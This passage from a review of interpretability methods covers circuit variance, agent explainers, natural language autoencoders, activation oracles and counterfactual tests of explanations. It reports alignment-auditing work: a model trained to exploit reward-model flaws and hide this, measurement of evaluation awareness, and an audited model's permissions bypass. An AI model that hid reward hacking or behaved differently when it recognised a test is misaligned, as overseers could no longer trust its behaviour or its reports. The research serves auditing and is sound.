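Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence for a circuit, because it only means that the experimenters found no significant difference. With too little data, a poor circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes.

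### Different circuits for the same task

These tests take the circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether the search would find the same circuit again. They repeated common automated searches on 100 resampled versions of the data, using GPT-2 and two Llama models with a billion parameters each, and also varied the prompts and settings. Small changes produced very different circuits, partly because the effect of a single edge varies widely between inputs, even when calculated exactly. Fast approximations add more noise, and a cut-off for including edges can turn small differences in scores into large differences in the circuit's structure.

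Better search methods reduce the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits found with a method called CEAP overlapped more than those found with a widely used alternative, and matched the model's behaviour about as well. The study also found that differently worded prompts activate distinct circuits, and recommends analysing them separately.

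Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using some prompts with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But when they ran each circuit on the other kinds of prompt, the edges that seemed specific to one kind also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of prompt found different edges.

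To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in six models that used separate components for the two rules. They could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points in the copying task, and they didn't examine what happens inside components. The results are a good reason to run a circuit on the other group's prompts before explaining why two circuits differ. They also suggest that an explanation should rely on edges that most searches find, not on the details of a single search.

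The way researchers isolate a circuit also affects how accurate it appears. Some keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. In the copying task, this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. A description of the selected connections can then score well because of connections it doesn't cover.

### AI agents as testers

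Writing explanations as graphs and designing interventions takes skilled work, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called HyVE and a benchmark for testing it, AgenticInterpBench. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, in small models trained to follow known programs. For example, one model computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One component detects each "x" and another combines the results across positions.

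HyVE receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and works on one component at a time:

1. Observe: it plans and runs code to inspect the component's activations or attention.
2. Hypothesise: it proposes what the component does.
3. Validate: it plans an intervention, states which result would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the code and decides.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. If none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. It then assigns every component one of five general roles, describes what each does, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Khan and colleagues tested it with four language models:

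| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. Because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Qwen identified two-thirds of the roles but only a quarter of the tasks, so getting most roles right doesn't guarantee a correct account of the circuit, although Qwen's more detailed descriptions were also poor. Gemini had the best task score despite mediocre component descriptions. An agent can often guess the task from the examples alone.

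Most problems arose in validation rather than in forming hypotheses. On 17 components that people checked by hand, the hypotheses of the three stronger models nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often failed to run them, while Claude ran its code reliably but designed weaker tests. In one example, an agent claimed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but its plan tested only whether the component mattered for spam, not whether it combined information. These models are no longer the strongest available, and coding errors are probably rarer now. A test that checks only half of a claim is harder to notice than a coding error, because the code still runs and returns a result.

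Skipping validation lowered task accuracy by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen, so many answers were already right before any test. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model but had no prescribed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did, but performed an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the model containing the circuit. A filter that accepts explanations from agents should check the record of what they ran, since a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested anything.

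Results on the benchmark may not hold for ordinary language models. Llama 3 8B uses a circuit of ten components to add three numbers. Gemini, which gave the best descriptions on the benchmark, described only one of these components correctly, while Claude described eight and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. This test covered only one circuit.

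HyVE tests components separately and then writes an account of how they fit together, but it never intervenes to test that account. An agent that already has a hypothesis for every component could write the hypotheses as a graph and use causal scrubbing to test its explanation of the whole circuit.

### Agents that revise feature labels

Similar agents can improve the labels of single features before anyone uses those labels in a circuit. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write four explanations for each SAE feature, based on the ten excerpts that activated it most. For each explanation, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. If the result flatly contradicts the prediction, the agent can also keep the explanation and try another text to find out why. It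 may accept several explanations for a feature that responds to several things.

The agent's tests often narrow a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds only to "can't". Another feature was labeled as locks that coordinate parts of a computer program. The agent confirmed that it was active on such code in several programming languages and inactive on "He turned the lock on the door."

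For 120 features from three models, Han and colleagues compared the results with explanations from Neuronpedia's method, also written by GPT-5. The share of new texts written from the explanation that activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59 on average. Accuracy in predicting activations on unseen text rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The smaller gain is probably the better measure of improvement, because while revising, the agent practises writing texts that activate the feature.

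Han and colleagues describe success at writing text that activates a feature as evidence of "causal validity". But it supports only the claim about when the feature is active, because the experiment never changes the feature or examines the model's output.

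## Do readings of a model's activations explain its behaviour?

The explanations in earlier sections describe lasting parts of a model, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit. Other methods translate the whole activation at a single token into a passage of text that a researcher can read alongside the conversation. Auditors use these readings to explain particular behaviours, such as why a model misreported a tool's result or answered an English question in Russian. Such explanations make claims about causes, but taking a reading changes nothing in the model, so a reading on its own provides only observational evidence for them.

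### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

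Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt activation ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Nobody has to label the activations or know in advance what they contain.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

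FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could quote the input. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's wording close to that style. Some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose. The team also looked for a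 private code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### False statements in the readings

NLAs often invent details. To find out which claims deserve more trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the claims about the input text in explanations from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the passage never cites.

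True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims reliably. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that a judge model could verify. Applying the reward throughout training led the verbaliser to make fewer false claims, apparently by becoming vaguer. Applying it only for a short final phase made the claims much more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge could only compare claims with the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, the ones that matter most for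 explaining behaviour.

### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA also provides a way to test its own explanations, because the reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and took the difference, Δ. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

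h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half of the time, however, and some lines came out garbled.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation of the activation at the end of that line to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did.

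This is good evidence that the activation at that token influences the choice of number. It is weaker evidence for the explanation's wording, because a random vector is an easy control to beat. An edit to an unrelated claim, scaled to the same size, would be a fairer control. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### NLAs in audits

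Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and the NLAs' explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

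Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of it in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because they depend on arbitrary choices, such as reading 50 random tokens per response.

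The most demanding test was an auditing game, in which an agent investigates a model that researchers have deliberately altered. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which grade responses during training, and to conceal this. Its training text included fabricated documents about a study of 52 such flaws, one of which was a preference for recipes with chocolate. To win, the agent had to discover that the target's odd habits came from its knowledge of these flaws. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect the habits to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

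### Identifying an activation and describing it

A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this does not make the explanation a true description of what the activation does. They imagine an explanation which says that the activation appears with apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it reflects the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A false account of the activation's role could therefore score as well as the true one.

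The deletion experiment fits the argument that the score rewards closeness and not truth, because deleting false claims related to the text lowered the score more than deleting unrelated false claims. In further support, Bazzani and Mossing found that as they continued training their NLAs, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem.

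The way the verbaliser learns to write is another reason for caution. Claude wrote the initial summaries from a prompt to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text, so phrases about the model's thoughts began as another model's guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof. They recommend looking for themes that recur in the explanations across tokens, treating these as hypotheses, and corroborating them with independent methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers could look for the faulty translations in the training data, but with a real hidden objective they would have no known answer to check against. The checks on evaluation awareness show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. This could be a belief about being in a test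 or a response to artificial wording or benchmark formatting.

This objection seems right about the evidence. A claim about the text is more likely to be true if it recurs, but nobody has shown that the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning. The objection matters less when people use an explanation only to decide where to look, because the faulty training examples were there whether or not the NLA had described the activations correctly.

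Šekrst and Geld also propose a remedy in which the tester edits only the part of an explanation that describes the activation's role. If the rebuilt activation does not change, the score does not support that part, and the tester marks it unverified. If it does change, the tester steers the model with the difference and checks whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates each claim in an explanation separately, but checks only whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, not whether it describes the computation that follows.

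### Activation oracles

An NLA writes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not include what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle instead answers plain-language questions about an activation. It is usually a copy of the target model with some extra training, and it receives the activation in its first layer along with the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on a diverse set of tasks matched or exceeded earlier methods on auditing benchmarks.

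The question can influence an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and put the options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the last one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names. An NLA can also invent things, but it isn't given a question that could suggest what the auditor expects.

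*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the main problems with current oracles. The team's improved training made oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also note that an oracle may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text, which makes its performance hard to evaluate.

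### Do readings add anything to the input text?

If a reading only repeats what the model has just read, an auditor could read the input instead. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with two older methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). One of them, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle does. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, the same score that Llama got from the text alone. For the Ministral model, the text alone did better, with 0.68 against 0.61. The tests therefore could not show that LIT had learned anything from the activations that was missing from the text.

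The team then trained a target model on biographies of made-up people, so that its information differed from that of LIT's own model. They used LIT to answer questions about those people from the target's activations. When a person's details fitted the associations of their name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details, and to zero when they used invented countries. LIT's answers apparently came from its own model's associations with the names.

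The reverse experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers taught the invented facts to the describing model and took activations from a target that had never seen them. LIT still gave the "correct" details 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each detail had at most ten possible values, but the target could not have supplied the invented words.

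The earlier failures may have occurred partly because the information was hard to read from the activations by any method. In a related experiment, a probe trained directly on the target's activations identified the details of new people only 18% to 38% of the time. These results also come from small models and older methods.

A similar doubt applies to the auditing game. Anthropic built the NLA from the altered Haiku model, so the verbaliser's weights already encoded the fabricated study. When its explanations mentioned reward-model flaws, that information may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. Such a result can still help an auditor find out what the target has learned, since the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, but it is less useful for establishing what information the target was using at a particular moment.

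More recent work has found readings that add useful information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate when given NLA explanations of its activations than when given the text, for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Some of these inferences may have come from the verbaliser, but either way the explanations revealed information that was missing from Qwen's answers when it was given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger reader, had less to gain from the explanations because it did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

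### CHIVE: explanations tested by editing prompts

None of these tests directly measures whether readings help to explain behaviour. One way to do that is counterfactual simulatability: a good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this standard to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

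1. Sample: the target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour, and this question then stays fixed.
3. Investigate: an Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model apply the yes/no question to see how much the behaviour's frequency has changed.
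4. Verify: an independent judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. For example, it gave 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 for randomNum(10, 2). It made the mistake just as often when given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not responsible. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

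The judge and the agent are both Opus 4.6, so the judge is independent only in that it works separately. This matters less because the researchers don't treat the agent's explanations as correct answers. They turn individual experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A mistake by the agent or the judge can therefore affect which claims enter the test, but not whether a claim counts as true. The labels still depend on a model to recognise the behaviour. The false claims are plausible because they all come from hypotheses that the agent thought worth testing.

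The researchers also removed claims that named a vague cause, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or had results that did not recur when they repeated the experiment. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript of the original conversation and one of these claims, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also call a tool that read Gemma's activations, up to five times. These predictors could question an activation oracle, get NLA explanations for up to 32 tokens per call, or see the most active SAE features at those tokens, with their labels. They could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

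These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two clearly harmed Gemini's predictions. The results were similar for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 claims before filtering. They did not meaningfully change with different numbers of tool calls or tokens, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

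The predictors did use what they read. In one case, a user pasted code that a program had reconstructed from compiled software, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never mentioned reconstructed code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would probably make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone.

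In another case, Gemma called a tool with the name of a real streamer, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor that read them to treat the default setting as irrelevant. The predictor that read only the transcript had found that the name appeared nowhere else.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement mainly to how little causal information the readings contained. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the transcript generally showed both already. The outputs almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour. Among 479 claims for which the edit changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the NLA explanations that the predictor had requested for only three.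 Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but combining them with the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

The predictors may also have given too much weight to what the NLAs didn't mention. When an NLA changed a predictor's answer, the change was toward "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

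### How far the result extends

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools may still be useful. Anyone who can run the model could answer the test's questions by editing the prompt, but auditors mostly need the tools when they can't run such an experiment. Most of the behaviours tested were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Auditors also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading.

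In a comment on a forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors considers the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but expects them to be most useful where experiments on inputs and outputs are hard to design. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised a test. Testing this would require a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is very difficult to construct.

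Auditors often claim that a model knew or believed something, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal prediction about a different situation. They conclude that causal claims from these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also recommend that audit reports distinguish findings that only the tool revealed from those a reader could have drawn from the transcript.

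Activation readings are often defended as a source of hypotheses, even if they can't settle them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four case studies from the NLA paper, including the language switching. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. In every case, the cause that the NLA had helped to find was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The descriptions may have contained unintended clues, because the people who wrote them knew the answers. Still, the result suggests that auditors of a known behaviour often need more help choosing between hypotheses than thinking of them.

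### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer measured in the experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B using investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B using investigations it had run on itself. They used roughly 40,000 claims for each model.

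Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits on new transcripts, including transcripts from a source not used in their training. Their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same transcripts.

The training also carried over to a different task. A user described a dispute, gave an opinion on who was to blame, and asked for the model's verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still said yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

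A model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without drawing on its internal state. To check this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true. The models had probably learned general patterns in behaviour that another model can learn too. Earlier work with the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, and the researchers are unsure why the results differ.

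Training the models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An explanation that helps a weak predictor may therefore be worse than no explanation for someone who can already learn a lot from the transcript.

### Why the tools do better in auditing games

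CHIVE and auditing games require different kinds of information, which may explain why the tools failed on the first but succeeded in the second. The answer in an auditing game is usually absent from the conversation. For example, researchers may train a model to keep a particular word secret, and an auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active when the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. This isolated what the training had changed and revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. The mentions of reward-model flaws in Anthropic's game also stood out because the conversation didn't contain them.

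In CHIVE, the cause is normally visible, like the parameter names in Gemma's script, but the predictor has to work out which of many visible details it is. A reading that repeats several of them doesn't help. Auditing agents could also test ideas from a reading by questioning the target model, whereas CHIVE's predictors could not run experiments. Success in the games may not carry over to unaltered models either, since Karvonen and colleagues note that results can depend heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour.

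It is worth investigating a reading that includes something missing from the transcript. A reading that repeats part of the prompt is weak evidence that this part caused the behaviour.

Better readings may not solve this problem. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's explanation to decide whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's scores stopped improving early in training, and improvements to the NLA that helped on most other tests made no difference here. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different input. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the connection between cause and behaviour is visible only in the model's weights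 or circuits, but they also think current tools may be failing to reveal it.

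## How are the checks combined into a filter?

A filter keeps an explanation, rejects it or sends it back for rewriting, based on the results of several checks. It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, so that fewer explanations need the expensive ones. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs less than a cent per feature, whereas *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which tests explanations of image models, budgeted about $2.20 for crowdsourced ratings of a single explanation.

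### From cheap scores to interventions

The tester first has to choose which claim to test. An explanation of what a feature makes the model write shouldn't fail because it predicts the feature's activity badly, so it should go straight to an intervention. For the claim that the model uses a feature as described, the stages could be as follows:

| Stage | Keep | Reject | Send back |
|---|---|---|---|
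| 1. Observational score, with near misses in the test text | Explanations that fit the active text and exclude the inactive text | Those still close to chance after a fixed number of rewrites | Those that are too broad or too narrow, along with the excerpts they got wrong |
| 2. Null baselines | Those that beat shuffled explanations and rules that ignore the explanation | Those that don't | Those that fit similar features equally well |
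| 3. Repeat runs on new text, with the wording fixed | Those whose average score stays above the threshold | Those whose average falls below it | Those that hold for only one kind of text |
| 4. Intervention with matched controls | Those whose predicted effect occurs | Those whose effect goes the other way | Those whose effect suggests a different role |

An explanation that shows no clear effect in stage 4 may still describe the feature's activity correctly. The filter can keep it but label it as a description of activity only.

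These checks come from published work, but their sequence and the rules for acting on each result are a synthesis. Researchers often use stages 1 and 4 to judge individual explanations, but have mostly used null baselines and repeat runs to judge whole pipelines or metrics. A complete automated system is still a proposal. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a pipeline that would form hypotheses about a model, test them and correct the model, but calls it a research agenda and "not a finished system".

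Lamsiyah and colleagues don't prescribe an order, but they grade the evidence for each kind of claim. For a feature's role in a mechanism, an intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes a control for the SAE's reconstruction error. If h is the original activation, z the list of feature activations and D the matrix of decoder directions, a tester who changes z to z′ should set the activation to

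h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This changes the chosen features and keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to reproduce. Replacing h with the SAE's edited output would also delete that part, and the tester couldn't tell which change caused the effect.

### A worked example

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 explanations are true. An observational check passes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A causal check then passes 70% of the remaining true ones and 10% of the remaining false ones. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

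| | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| After the observational check | 2,400 | 2,100 | 4,500 | 53% |
| After the causal check | 1,680 | 210 | 1,890 | 89% |

Each check multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by the ratio of its two pass rates:

3/7 × 80/30 × 70/10 = 8

The filter therefore keeps eight true explanations for every false one. It also loses 1,320 of the 3,000 true ones, or 44%.

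Running the two checks in the reverse order would leave the same 1,890 explanations but take more compute. If a causal check takes 20 times as much compute as an observational one, the original order takes as much as 100,000 observational checks, and the reverse order takes as much as 202,800.

The calculation assumes that false explanations that pass the first check are no more likely than other false explanations to pass the second. This may be wrong if the checks share errors. For example, a scorer that mistakes all formal writing for legal writing could wrongly accept "legal language" both when it sorts excerpts and when it judges steered text. If the surviving false explanations passed the causal check 40% of the time instead of 10%, the filter would keep 840 false explanations along with the 1,680 true ones, and only 67% of those it kept would be true. Someone who saw only the totals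 might think the filter had improved, because it would keep 2,520 explanations instead of 1,890.

### Choosing the best of several explanations

Sending failed explanations back for revision can recover some of the lost features. In 2023, OpenAI raised its explanation scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded. But each rewrite is also another chance for a false explanation to pass. If an explainer writes three false explanations of a feature, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 66%.

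The same problem affects best-of-k selection, in which an explainer writes k candidate explanations and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for about 4.6 cents each. One neuron was active on fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Of five candidates, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86 on simulation, and the other four scored 0.28 or less. Average scores rose quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly, following a power law.

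Some of the gain from best-of-k selection is luck. Suppose 25 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score will be about 0.10 above the average, and this lead will disappear on new text. Choi and colleagues measured this inflation for 100 neurons by choosing descriptions on one set of excerpts and rescoring them on another. Scores fell by only 0.04 on average.

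Testing on new excerpts can't reveal a bias in the scorer, however. The team's scorer was a small model trained on automated descriptions, and they warn that it could learn to reward patterns people can't interpret. They therefore repeated a comparison between automated descriptions and a human expert's, using Llama 3.1 70B without this training as the scorer. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 to the expert's 0.55 with the trained scorer, and 0.38 to 0.34 with Llama. So their advantage did not depend entirely on the trained scorer, although both scorers measured success at simulation.

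A different metric gave a less favourable result. *FADE* presents its own descriptions of these neurons, which scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. But the prompts used to write them had been improved using FADE, so this comparison also selects and evaluates with the same method. A filter should use one set of texts to choose the best candidate and another to decide whether to accept it, preferably with a different scorer and kind of test.

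Earlier work trained explainers only on high-scoring descriptions, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also trains them to predict the results of interventions.

### Controlling false discoveries

Even without rewrites, a filter that tests thousands of explanations will pass some by chance. If 7,000 explanations are no better than shuffled ones, a significance test at the 5% level will still pass about 350 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the explanations that pass. The tester sorts the p-values of all m explanations from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

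p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

where q is the acceptable share. The first k explanations pass. With m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, for example, 1,000 can pass if the thousandth p-value is at most 0.01. Chance alone would produce at most about 100 p-values that low, or 10% of those that passed. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive dependence.

The tester can compute the p-values from shuffled explanations, but needs enough shuffles for each explanation. With 100 shuffles per explanation, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. In this example, no explanation can pass unless at least 991 explanations score higher than all of their shuffled versions.

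The guarantee also covers only the null hypothesis being tested. Beating shuffled explanations shows that an explanation carries some information about the feature, but the explanation may still be wrong. A list with a 10% false discovery rate on this test could still consist mostly of explanations that are too broad.

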